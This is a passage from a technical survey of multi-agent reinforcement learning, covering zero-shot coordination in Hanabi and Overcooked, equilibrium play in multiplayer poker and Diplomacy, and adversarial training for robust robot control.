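The losses in the table are calculated from the averages beside them. For Small 3, the paper instead reports losses of 62.5% and 8.2%, which don't match its averages.

Population training made swapped pairs perform much better on every map, though the original pairs did slightly worse on two of them. Most of the benefit came from the first few policies. On Small 4, the loss was 25% with three levels of policies, 16% with five and 15% with ten. In two other games, gathering apples and walking to a destination, even agents trained with one partner lost almost nothing when swapped, presumably because those tasks need little coordination.

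The proportional loss can be misleading on its own, because agents that do equally badly with every partner have a loss of zero. Later papers usually report both averages, calling D the self-play score and O the cross-play score.

### Ten equally good conventions

Finding an equilibrium doesn't prevent overfitting to training partners. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two strangers who each choose one of ten levers. Both get 1 point if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise.

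Both players choosing the same lever is an equilibrium, whichever of the ten levers they choose. Each of these ten equilibria gives the highest possible payoff and has a NashConv of zero. Self-play easily finds one of them, but which one is random. Two agents from separate runs therefore match only one time in ten, which gives a cross-play score of 0.1 and a joint policy correlation loss of 90%.

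In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium policies are interchangeable, so an equilibrium policy can't do worse because its opponent learned a different equilibrium. When players share the same interests, equilibrium policies generally aren't interchangeable, and a policy's payoff depends on its partner following the same convention.

An agent that expects optimal play can gain when an opponent errs but lose when a partner does. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small decision trees. In the zero-sum tree, the agent takes a branch where it expects 3 points from an optimal opponent, and gets 7 when the opponent errs. In the cooperative tree, it takes a branch that would give both players 8 points, but its partner errs and they get 1, the worst possible result. An agent that has never played with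 people can therefore beat them at a competitive game but may be a poor teammate.

### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, prevents agents from relying on arbitrary choices. It uses the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling its states, actions and observations that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game, any reordering of the ten levers is a symmetry. Instead of maximising J(π₁, π₂), the agents' shared payoff, Other-Play maximises

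E_φ[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where φ is a randomly chosen symmetry and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabelling.

Suppose one of the ten levers pays only 0.9. Self-play never settles on it, because both players can get 1 elsewhere. Other-Play randomly relabels the other nine levers, which are symmetric, so an agent that chooses one of them matches its partner only one time in nine and earns 0.11 on average. The relabelling never changes the 0.9 lever, so choosing it earns 0.9 every time. Two separately trained Other-Play agents therefore both choose it.

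In practice, each agent sees its own randomly relabelled version of the game in every training episode. Hu and colleagues tested this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other limited hints about colour or rank and try to build five coloured stacks in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Swapping the colours doesn't change the game, so they used colour swaps as the symmetries. They trained twelve agents per method, using three seeds for each of four network designs.

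| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With an extra task, predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so a developer who looked only at those would miss the problem. One ordinary agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while a partner from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

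Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random seed, so a good cross-play score doesn't guarantee good play with people.

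Other-Play removes only the conventions that break a known symmetry. One agent learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention is just as arbitrary, but Other-Play does not remove it because it treats all colours alike. The designer also has to know the symmetries in advance. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) relaxes this requirement by learning transformations that preserve the payoff of good self-play policies. Using them also improved cross-play in Hanabi, but they are approximate and the method may miss some symmetries.

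### Training with a model of human play

An agent that will play with people can train with a model of how people play. Carroll and colleagues tried this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for delivering soup. They recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and trained a network to imitate the players, a method called behaviour cloning. They then trained an agent with PPO to work with this clone, which they treated as a fixed part of the environment. The agent learns an approximate best response to the clone, which is a more useful partner than another copy of the agent.

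Carroll and colleagues tested the agents with 60 people. The agent trained with the clone did better than two kinds of self-play agent in three kitchens and about as well as the better one in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only one and waited while their partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they would move in only one direction and kept colliding with their human partner until the person gave way.

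The clone was a poor model of human play in two of the kitchens, and it couldn't adapt during a game as people do. Carroll and colleagues also considered that the clone may have helped because it played more randomly than a self-play partner, which exposed the agent to more situations, whether or not the clone resembled a human. They thought this unlikely, though a later experiment gives it some support. In the board game Diplomacy, researchers have instead used a human model during equilibrium training to pull the agent's play toward that of humans.

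### Training with many partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an Overcooked agent with a wide range of artificial partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 self-play agents with different seeds, and save each one at the start of training, when it reaches half of its final reward, and at the end.
2. Freeze all 96 saved agents and train a new agent as a best response to the whole set.

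Partners trained from different seeds follow different conventions, and early versions are less skilled. Fictitious self-play also uses past versions, but to prevent cycling. Freezing the partners matters because they then can't learn the new agent's habits, so it has to adapt to them.

The method depended heavily on the less skilled partners, which were early versions of the trained agents. With a clone of human play, the full method averaged 10.6 deliveries per episode, compared with 4.7 when the training pool contained only fully trained agents. With a partner that acted at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. Varying the partners' network designs helped only when the pool had no early versions.

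In a study with 114 people, participants delivered more soup with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with any of the alternatives, including an agent trained with a model that imitated human play. They also preferred it as a partner. This supports the idea that training with varied partners can matter more than training with humanlike ones. The comparison may be unfair to human models, though, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and used half of that data to build the model for training. They suggest combining the two approaches.

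A large pool of partners can still leave out what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen where tomato soup takes more moves than onion soup. All the fully trained partners make onion soup, since it earns more. When the Fictitious Co-Play agent meets a person who wants to make tomato soup, it spoils their plan. Training partners from more seeds wouldn't help, because every self-play agent optimises the same reward. The proposed solution is to include partners with other preferences, even if they earn less.

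Independent runs may also repeat the same few conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) looks for different ones by favouring new partners that score low in cross-play with those already found. In its Overcooked study, an agent trained with this pool was the only one to beat the average score of people playing with an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

### High entropy and independent implementations

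Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, used a much simpler method to achieve better cross-play in Hanabi than the specialised algorithms did. They trained ordinary PPO agents with a larger entropy bonus, then had them always choose their most probable action during play. The table compares an entropy coefficient of 0.01 with one of 0.05 (0.08 for five players).

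| Players | Low entropy: self-play | Low entropy: cross-play | High entropy: self-play | High entropy: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The previous best cross-play score for two players was 24.30. These averages come from only four or five training runs per setting, but the differences between low and high entropy are far larger than the variation between runs.

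The bonus works for much the same reason as in zero-sum games. When training converges, each player's policy satisfies π(a) ∝ exp(q(a)/α), as in magnetic mirror descent with a uniform magnet. When α is small, this equation can have many solutions, one for each convention. Forkel and colleagues prove that above some finite α the equation has only one solution, which treats symmetric actions alike, and that exact gradient learning reaches it from any starting point. They had also claimed to prove convergence for ordinary training, which takes noisy steps of finite size, but they found an error and now present it as a conjecture.

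The entropy bonus must reward randomness only at the current decision, as PPO's does. Some methods also reward actions that lead to situations with more room for randomness. Forkel and colleagues construct a game in which this extra reward encourages agents to adopt arbitrary conventions, however large the bonus is.

High entropy can also prevent agents from finding the best compatible policy. In one test game, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can send Bob an "on" or "off" signal without losing points, show him the pet for a deduction, or end the game and earn 1 point. The signals have no agreed meaning, so separately trained agents should show the pet. When this deducts 3 points, for a total of 7, agents with a high enough entropy bonus learn to do so. When it deducts 8, the total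 would still be 2, but Alice learns to end the game instead, because a strong bonus makes Bob guess wrong too often for showing the pet to score more. Agents in the lever game would have the same difficulty, since the 0.9 lever is the worst choice with a partner who acts almost at random.

Yokai, a newer cooperative game that researchers use as an alternative to Hanabi, shows this limit on a larger scale. Agents from separate training runs became compatible only when the entropy bonus was so strong that they could barely learn to play.

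All these cross-play scores come from agents that share most of their code, but in practice an agent may meet partners built by other developers. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026), Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues tested whether this matters for Other-Play in Yokai. They made 22 implementations by varying details such as the network design and learning-rate schedule, trained each with eight seeds, and discarded the 11 whose agents played too poorly with copies of themselves. Among the rest, agents from the same implementation averaged 4.89 points in cross-play and agents from different ones averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error.

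This suggests that changing only the seed is a reasonable test, at least for this method and game. But Wolski and colleagues chose the variations themselves, so their experiment can't cover everything that separate teams might do differently. It also assumes that all developers agree to use Other-Play, and it doesn't test how well the agents would play with people.

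## Equilibrium play with more than two players

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy earns at least the value of the game whatever the opponent does. With three or more players, this guarantee does not hold, even if the payoffs add up to zero. Self-play has nevertheless produced a superhuman agent for six-player poker. In the seven-player board game Diplomacy, a similar approach produced agents that did poorly among human-like players.

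### The Lemonade Stand game

*The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011) describes a game in which three players simultaneously choose where to set up their stands among twelve evenly spaced spots around an island. Customers go to the nearest stand. Each stand earns the sum of its distances to the next stand clockwise and the next anticlockwise. If two stands share a spot, they earn 6 each and the third earns 12. If all three share a spot, they earn 8 each. The total is always 24, so subtracting 8 from every payoff makes the game zero-sum.

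| Positions of Alice, Bob and Candy | Payoffs | Can anyone gain by moving alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 4 and 8 o'clock | 8, 8, 8 | No |
| 12, 6 and 3 o'clock | 9, 9, 6 | No |
| 1, 3 and 2 o'clock | 11, 11, 2 | Yes |

Three separate spots form an equilibrium whenever no gap between neighbouring stands is longer than six. The first two rows are both equilibria, but Candy earns 8 in one and 6 in the other, so the game has no single value for her. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) notes that this can happen in games that are not both two-player and zero-sum.

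The third row can result when each player computes an equilibrium separately. Suppose Alice's solution puts the stands at 1, 5 and 9 o'clock, Bob's at 3, 7 and 11, and Candy's at 2, 6 and 10. Each of these equilibria would give everyone 8. But if each player takes the first spot listed in their own solution, Candy earns 2, the lowest payoff in the game. If all three pick an evenly spaced equilibrium at random, someone earns less than 6 in 41.7% of rounds.

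Two players can also do this to a third on purpose. Suppose Candy is at 2 o'clock, Alice at 6 and Bob at 10. If Alice alone moves to 1 o'clock, her payoff falls from 8 to 4. But if Bob moves to 3 o'clock at the same time, Alice and Bob each earn 11 and Candy earns 2. A Nash equilibrium doesn't rule this out, because it only requires that no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

Candy can guarantee herself an average of at least 6 by choosing a spot at random. No policy guarantees more, because Alice and Bob can stand opposite each other, and every spot then pays Candy 6. If all three choose at random, they are in an equilibrium that pays each of them 8 on average. So even if Candy plays her equilibrium policy, Alice and Bob can take 2 from her by coordinating.

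Nine teams entered programs in each of the 2009 and 2010 competitions, with 100 rounds per game. Two of the three programs in a game stood opposite each other in 67.6% of rounds in the first competition and 96.7% in the second, compared with 22.9% for random play. In an earlier trial, a program that never moved had beaten various more sophisticated ones, presumably because others could easily settle opposite it. Computing an equilibrium is easy in this game, but a program's success depended on getting another player to join it in one.

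### Coarse correlated equilibrium

Some learning methods keep each player's average regret close to zero in any finite game, with any number of players. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average policies then approach a Nash equilibrium. With more players, low regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution μ over everyone's joint actions such that, for every player i and every fixed action a′,

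E_μ[u_i(a)] ≥ E_μ[u_i(a′, a_−i)].

Here a is the joint action drawn from μ, a_−i is the other players' part of it, and u_i is player i's payoff. The inequality means that no player would gain by committing to one action before the draw.

Let μ be the record of past play, with each round equally likely. The left-hand side is then player i's actual average payoff, and the right-hand side is the average payoff they would have received by always playing a′. If average regret is close to zero for every player, the inequalities hold up to a small error.

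However, the record can contain correlations that disappear when each player's policy is averaged separately. Suppose two players each choose left or right. If both choose left they earn 2 each, if both choose right they earn 1 each, and otherwise they earn nothing. A third player has no choices and loses whatever the other two win, which makes the game zero-sum. Suppose also that the first two both chose left in half of the past rounds and both chose right in the other half. Each earned 1.5 per round on average. Always choosing left would have earned either of them 1, and always choosing right 0.5, so neither has any regret.

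Each player's average policy is to choose left half the time. If they follow these policies independently, they mismatch in half of the rounds and average 0.75. Either player could raise this average to 1 by always choosing left, so the average policies are not an equilibrium. To reproduce the original 1.5, the players would need a shared signal for which past round to copy. *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes coarse correlated equilibrium as a relaxation of Nash equilibrium that allows this kind of correlation.

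### The difficulty of finding a Nash equilibrium

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but finding one can be hard. Linear programming finds one efficiently in two-player zero-sum games, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for other two-player games. Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that such an algorithm would have surprising consequences throughout complexity theory.

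Finding an equilibrium in a three-player zero-sum game is at least as hard as finding one in a general two-player game. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who has no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the other two's total, as in the left-right example. Even approximating an equilibrium is hard in the worst case.

These results concern the worst case, so self-play may still find an equilibrium in a particular game. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) notes that fictitious play and counterfactual regret minimization can still run with more than two players but fail to solve some small three-player games.

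### How Pluribus works

Brown and Sandholm built Pluribus to play six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It first computes a policy, called the blueprint, for the whole game, and then improves that policy by search during play.

The blueprint comes from self-play with no human data. Brown and Sandholm first simplified the game by grouping similar hands and allowing between one and 14 bet sizes at each decision. The program then started from random play and repeated four steps:

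1. Choose one player to update, and play out a hand using everyone's current policy.
2. At each of that player's decisions, work out what the other actions would have earned. The program can do this because it knows all the policies.
3. Add the differences to a running total of regret for each action.
4. Give actions with higher totals a higher probability in future hands.

The training method is a form of counterfactual regret minimization. Early in training, it gives later iterations more weight, so the influence of the first random hands fades quickly. Training took eight days on one 64-core server, or 12,400 core-hours, and the server would have cost about $144 to rent.

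Pluribus mostly follows the blueprint in the first of the four betting rounds. After that, it searches for a better policy in the situation it has reached. Searching to the end of the hand would take too long, so it stops partway and estimates the value of each position where it stops.

In a game with hidden information, these values depend on how the opponents respond to the searcher's whole policy. If the search holds the opponents fixed at their equilibrium strategies, it can produce a policy as exploitable as always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors.

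Pluribus avoids this by letting each player choose among four policies for the rest of the hand: the blueprint and three versions of it that respectively fold, call and raise more often. An unbalanced policy then scores badly in the search, because an opponent can choose the continuation that does best against it. Pluribus also computes how it would play every hand it might hold before it acts, so that its bets don't reveal its cards.

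In the *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Brown and Sandholm estimate that stopping the search early reduced the computation by at least five orders of magnitude. They also explain that this kind of search has no theoretical guarantees and can do very badly in some cases, but tends to do better on average.

"Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker" presents Pluribus, a six-player poker program meant to consistently beat strong human players. The paper doesn't claim that Pluribus plays an equilibrium, and it questions whether an equilibrium would be the right goal in a game with that many players.

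### Results against professionals

Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats. The table gives its winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, after a statistical correction that removes much of the luck.

| Format | Hands | Winnings per hand | Standard error | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus, five professionals | 10,000 | 47.7 | 25.0 | 0.028 |
| Five copies of Pluribus, one professional | 10,000 | 32.7 | 14.9 | 0.014 |

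In the first format, 13 professionals took turns over 12 days. They knew which player was Pluribus and could track its habits from day to day. In the second, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands. Elias lost 40.2 thousandths of a big blind per hand (standard error 21.9) and Ferguson lost 25.2 (standard error 20.2), so Ferguson's result isn't statistically significant on its own.

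The evidence that Pluribus won is good but not overwhelming. A two-sided test of the first result would give a p-value of about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

A professional facing five copies of Pluribus is a single player deviating from Pluribus's policy, and at an equilibrium no such deviation would be profitable. The professionals' losses are consistent with equilibrium play, but a trained attacker might have done better. In the other format, one copy of Pluribus faces five professionals. An equilibrium gives no guarantee when five players deviate at once, so Pluribus's success there had to come from the way people actually play.

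### Coalitions in six-player poker

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) describes six-player poker as highly adversarial. On this view, self-play works there because players have few opportunities to cooperate. A player doesn't need an ally to win a pot, and poker rules forbid collusion.

The experiments fit this explanation but didn't test it. Brown and Sandholm told the professionals not to collude, and the copies of Pluribus couldn't collude because each followed a fixed policy without knowing who its opponents were. The results therefore don't show how Pluribus would do against two players working together. Still, a policy learned without human data succeeded at a table of experienced human players, so any conventions those players shared did not put Pluribus at a serious disadvantage.

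### When search makes a policy easier to exploit

Even without collusion, search can introduce weaknesses in multiplayer games. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) measures these weaknesses by the best-response gap, the most any one player could gain by deviating alone. In two-player zero-sum games, some search methods guarantee that the searching player's policy is no more exploitable than the blueprint, because whatever one player gains, the other loses.

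With three players, value can also move between the searcher's opponents. Suppose a change in the searcher's policy takes 1 point from Bob and gives it to Candy, leaving the searcher's own payoff unchanged. If Bob has another action that would avoid the loss, he can now gain 1 by deviating, so the gap rises from 0 to 1. Checking how much Bob can earn against the new policy would not reveal this, because the most he can earn is his original payoff.

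Li and Huang prove a limit on how far a given change can raise the gap. In a game with a constant total payoff, such as poker without a house fee, the increase is at most

A + ΣM + ε.

A is what the searcher could have gained over the blueprint in this part of the game, and ε is how much of that gain the search failed to find. ΣM is the sum of how much more each opponent could earn there by playing a best response than it earned under the blueprint. A program can calculate a tighter version of this limit after each search and keep the blueprint if the limit is too high.

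They tested this in three-player Kuhn and Leduc poker, counting a change as harmful if it raised the gap by more than 0.02 antes.

| Game | Search method | Harmful changes | Changes accepted by the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn | Best response to the blueprint | 80% | 5% |
| Kuhn | Standard safe search for two players | 29% | 41% |
| Kuhn | Search weighted as in Pluribus | 20% | 43% |
| Leduc | Best response to the blueprint | 12% | 80% |
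| Leduc | Standard safe search for two players | 2% | 86% |
| Leduc | Search weighted as in Pluribus | 2% | 87% |

The check accepted no harmful changes, but in Kuhn poker it also rejected many harmless ones. Best responses did the most harm because they did not account for how the other players might react.

We can't infer from these figures how often search harms Pluribus, because the test games are tiny and the theorem applies only to searches that continue to the end of the game, whereas Pluribus stops its search early.

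### Diplomacy agents trained from scratch

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. One player's unit can support another player's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. Researchers mostly study the "no-press" version, in which players can't talk. If nobody wins, each player's score is the square of their number of centres divided by the sum of all players' squared centre counts.

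Early Diplomacy agents learned from human games. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) trained a network on more than 150,000 of them and then improved it by self-play. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used no human data. On each turn, its agent, DORA, samples promising actions for every player, estimates the results with a neural network, and approximates an equilibrium of that turn by minimizing regret. It then trains its networks on these solutions. Since a turn can offer more than 10²⁰ actions, DORA also looks for new ones, as in double oracle, by making small changes to good ones.

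In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after correcting for luck. But an agent trained to exploit DORA won 90.5% of their games, which shows that DORA was still far from an equilibrium.

In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues placed one agent among six copies of another. An agent as strong as the others would score about 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier agent that combines search with networks trained on human games. The "human-started" agent used the same kind of learning as DORA but started with networks trained on human games, and it kept choosing its candidate actions from the human policy during training.

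| Lone agent | Six opponents | Lone agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-started agent | 2.2% |

Each of the two DORA runs did badly as an outsider among copies of the other, so differences in strength can't explain these results. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the runs probably reached different equilibria. Each group's play suits its own members, much like the conventions training partners develop in cooperative games. An outsider that supports the wrong attack gets little in return.

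The two-player version has the same map and rules for orders, so the huge number of actions can't be the main reason DORA struggles among human-like players. The most important difference is that players in the full game need to coordinate with some opponents against others. This makes the coalition explanation of Pluribus's success more plausible, although poker and Diplomacy differ in many other ways.

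### A penalty for departing from human play

Starting from human games isn't enough by itself, because self-play gradually moves the agent away from human habits. The 2022 paper therefore keeps a penalty in place throughout training. Let τ be a network's imitation of human play. Each player i maximises

u_i(π) − λ KL(π, τ),

where u_i(π) is the expected payoff and λ sets the strength of the penalty. After enough iterations of search, the policy approaches

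π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ),

where Q(a) is the average payoff of action a. This has the same form as magnetic mirror descent, with human play as a fixed magnet.

Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and action B 10%, but B would raise the player's score by 5 percentage points. With λ = 0.1, the policy chooses B about 15% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it chooses B about 94% of the time. The penalty matters most when actions are worth nearly the same, and an action that people almost never take has to be much better before the agent will choose it.

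During search, the agent, Diplodocus, repeatedly draws a separate λ for each player, so it models some opponents as closely imitating people and others as mostly maximising their score. It chooses its own move with a small λ, so it plays something close to a best response to a population of human-like players who also respond to one another.

Bakhtin and colleagues ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had one agent and six people, all anonymous. The agents were DORA, two versions of Diplodocus, and BRBot, which was trained as a best response to the imitation network. The ranks are by Elo rating among the 43 participants who played at least five games, and the errors are standard errors. The last column comes from separate games among a mix of AI agents.

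| Player | Rank | Average score with people | Games with people | Score among AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 | 28% ± 1% |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 | – |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 | 29% ± 1% |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 | 18% ± 1% |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 | 13% ± 1% |

DORA, which was trained to find an equilibrium without human data, did clearly worse than Diplodocus. BRBot, which was trained to beat fixed opponents, came much closer to Diplodocus. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament results alone don't distinguish Diplodocus from BRBot or from the best human players. But the games among AI agents show a clear gap between Diplodocus and BRBot, probably because BRBot learned to exploit blunders that the imitation network makes more often than people do.

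A contractor also ended many of the tournament's first 80 or so games too early. This affected the conditions of play but doesn't obviously favour one agent.

### Research on choosing an equilibrium

The human penalty makes training more stable and also helps determine which way of playing the agent learns. Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, tested this second effect of a magnet in small two-player zero-sum games with many equilibria. In Kuhn poker, for example, the first player can bluff with a jack at any rate from zero to a third and still be in equilibrium, if the rest of the policy matches that rate.

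Leal started the magnet at a chosen equilibrium and let it move during training as usual. Across five games, the final policy's probabilities differed from the requested ones by 0.007 on average. The result depended on the magnet, not on the agent's starting policy. But in one game, requests near the edge of the range failed. A request for 0.32 led to about 0.19, a different equilibrium.

In two-player zero-sum games, every equilibrium guarantees the same payoff, so the choice of equilibrium matters only against opponents who make mistakes. The choice matters more with three or more players, but Leal didn't test such games.

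Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, propose a learning rule that selects an equilibrium by its payoffs. Each player holds a belief about the other players' policies and periodically tests it against how they play. If the test fails, the player draws a new belief. Players also try new beliefs at random, but less often when their payoffs are higher. As a result, the process spends the longest in situations where even the worst-off player does well. Yang and Wu prove that in any finite game it converges to approximate equilibria that maximise the lowest payoff, measured on a suitable scale.

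In the Lemonade Stand game, this criterion favours even spacing, which gives each player a payoff of 8. It doesn't determine who stands where, so agents trained in separate groups could still choose clashing positions.

Other recent work extends two-player methods without solving the selection problem. For three-player Liar's Poker, Dewey and colleagues tried two versions of R-NaD, the method behind DeepNash. One kept the two-player penalty unchanged, and the other split each player's penalty equally among the opponents as a reward, which keeps the modified game zero-sum. Neither version has a convergence guarantee with three players.

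## Worst-case training for robustness

Robots often learn in a simulator, where weight, friction and wind never quite match the real world. A policy that maximizes reward in the simulator can fail when these conditions change. One remedy is to train the agent against an adversary that controls the conditions and gets rewarded when the agent fails. This turns the single-agent problem into a two-player zero-sum game. An equilibrium policy in this game guarantees the agent a minimum average payoff under every condition the adversary can create.

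### The environment as an opponent

Averaging over a fixed opponent's actions turns that opponent into part of the environment. Worst-case training does the reverse and turns part of the environment into an opponent. Let P be the environment's transition probabilities, and let 𝒫 be the set of all the versions of P that the designer considers possible. A robust Markov decision process asks for

max_π min_{P ∈ 𝒫} J(π, P),

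where J(π, P) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment P. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, trace this formulation to two papers from 2005.

The main alternative to worst-case training is domain randomization, which draws a new P from a fixed distribution in each training episode and maximises the average reward. It therefore trains a best response to a fixed mixture of environments, while the worst-case method looks for an equilibrium with an environment that responds to the agent.

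For small problems, dynamic programming can solve the robust version by working backwards from later states to earlier ones and assuming the worst transition at each step. This is straightforward if the adversary can choose separately in every state, but it can then combine conditions that can't occur together. For example, it can make a robot heavy when it climbs and light when it needs grip, although a real robot has one weight throughout. The resulting policy guards against these impossible combinations, so it may be too cautious.

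In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) also point out that it is often unclear how to obtain the set 𝒫 or how to extend these calculations to neural networks.

### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) train an adversary to push the robot, rather than listing possible environments. They assume that errors in a simulator act like extra forces. For example, a floor with more friction than expected acts like a force against the direction of motion.

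At each step, the agent moves the robot's joints and the adversary applies a force. The agent receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r. Training alternates between two phases:

1. Freeze the adversary and train the agent for a set number of iterations.
2. Freeze the agent and train the adversary.

Each phase is ordinary best-response training. The designer chooses where the forces act and how large they can be. In the experiments, the adversary could push the foot of a one-legged hopper, both feet of a two-legged walker, or the torso and feet of a running robot called HalfCheetah.

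The adversary learned effective attacks. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the adversary pushed in the direction of the cart's motion when the cart was moving fast and the pole was upright. The cart then had to speed up further to keep the pole from falling. A push in the opposite direction would have done less harm, because the cart could have slowed down.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 with the same learning algorithm but no adversary. All trained with standard masses and friction. When the researchers then changed the mass of the torso or pole, or the friction of the floor, the RARL policies generally kept more of their reward. They also did better when a new adversary trained against the frozen policies. Without disturbances, the best RARL policy scored higher than the best policy trained without an adversary in HalfCheetah (5,444 against 5,093)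 and the walker (5,854 against 5,418), and about the same in the other three tasks.

The ordinary policies were trained under only one set of conditions. The experiment therefore shows that training with disturbances helps, but not that a learned adversary is better than random pushes or randomized masses.

### Adversaries that change actions

Tessler and colleagues replace the set of possible environments with a single number α, which measures the adversary's control over the agent's actions. They study two versions:

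- **Probabilistic.** With probability α, the adversary's action replaces the agent's. This resembles a sudden push.
- **Noisy.** The robot carries out the blend (1 − α)a + αā, where a is the agent's action and ā the adversary's. This resembles a constant force, such as extra weight.

The probabilistic version is a special case of a robust Markov decision process. Its set 𝒫 contains every environment that executes the agent's action with probability 1 − α and some other policy's action with probability α.

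The two versions can require different kinds of policy. Suppose an agent on a line earns 1 point for each metre it moves, in either direction. The agent and the adversary can each order a move of up to 1 metre left or right, and α is one half. In the probabilistic version, the agent can always order 1 metre right. The adversary's best order is to stay put, so the agent earns 0.5 points on average.

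In the noisy version, if the adversary knows the agent will go right, it orders 1 metre left, and the two orders cancel out. If the agent instead picks left or right at random, it earns 0.5 on average whatever the adversary does. Tessler and colleagues prove that the probabilistic version always has a deterministic optimal policy, but the noisy version may not.

They also prove that an algorithm for the probabilistic version converges to the equilibrium value when its calculations are exact. Their neural-network implementation has no such guarantee, and it uses deterministic policies even for noisy actions. With α = 0.1, both the probabilistic and noisy-action versions did better than ordinary training on most of the simulated robots, even without disturbances. But in the pole-balancing task, the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the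 adversary may have been too strong for this task, or that settings chosen for the hopper didn't suit it.

### Instability in linear control

Alternating training can fail even in a very simple game. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied linear-quadratic control, in which the state changes linearly and the costs are quadratic. In one example, x is the system's distance from its target, u is the agent's control and w is the adversary's disturbance:

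x_{t+1} = 2.7x_t − 0.45u_t − 0.15w_t.

The agent tries to minimise the total of x² + u² − 2.0736w², and the adversary tries to maximise it. The last term penalises the adversary for using force. Because the game is zero-sum, this penalty benefits the agent by the same amount.

Both players choose actions in proportion to x, so that u = −Kx and w = −Lx. Each step then multiplies x by

m = 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L.

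The system is stable if m lies between −1 and 1. Starting from x = 1, the total cost is

(1 + K² − 2.0736L²) / (1 − m²).

At equilibrium, K is about −5.50 and L about 0.88, which gives m ≈ 0.36. Zhang and colleagues show two ways in which training can miss this point:

- **The adversary has no best response.** Suppose training starts with K = −4.6 and no disturbance. Then m = 0.63, so the system is stable. As the adversary raises L towards 2.47, m approaches 1. The top of the fraction stays above 9 while the bottom approaches zero, so the cost grows without limit. The adversary keeps raising L until the system is unstable.
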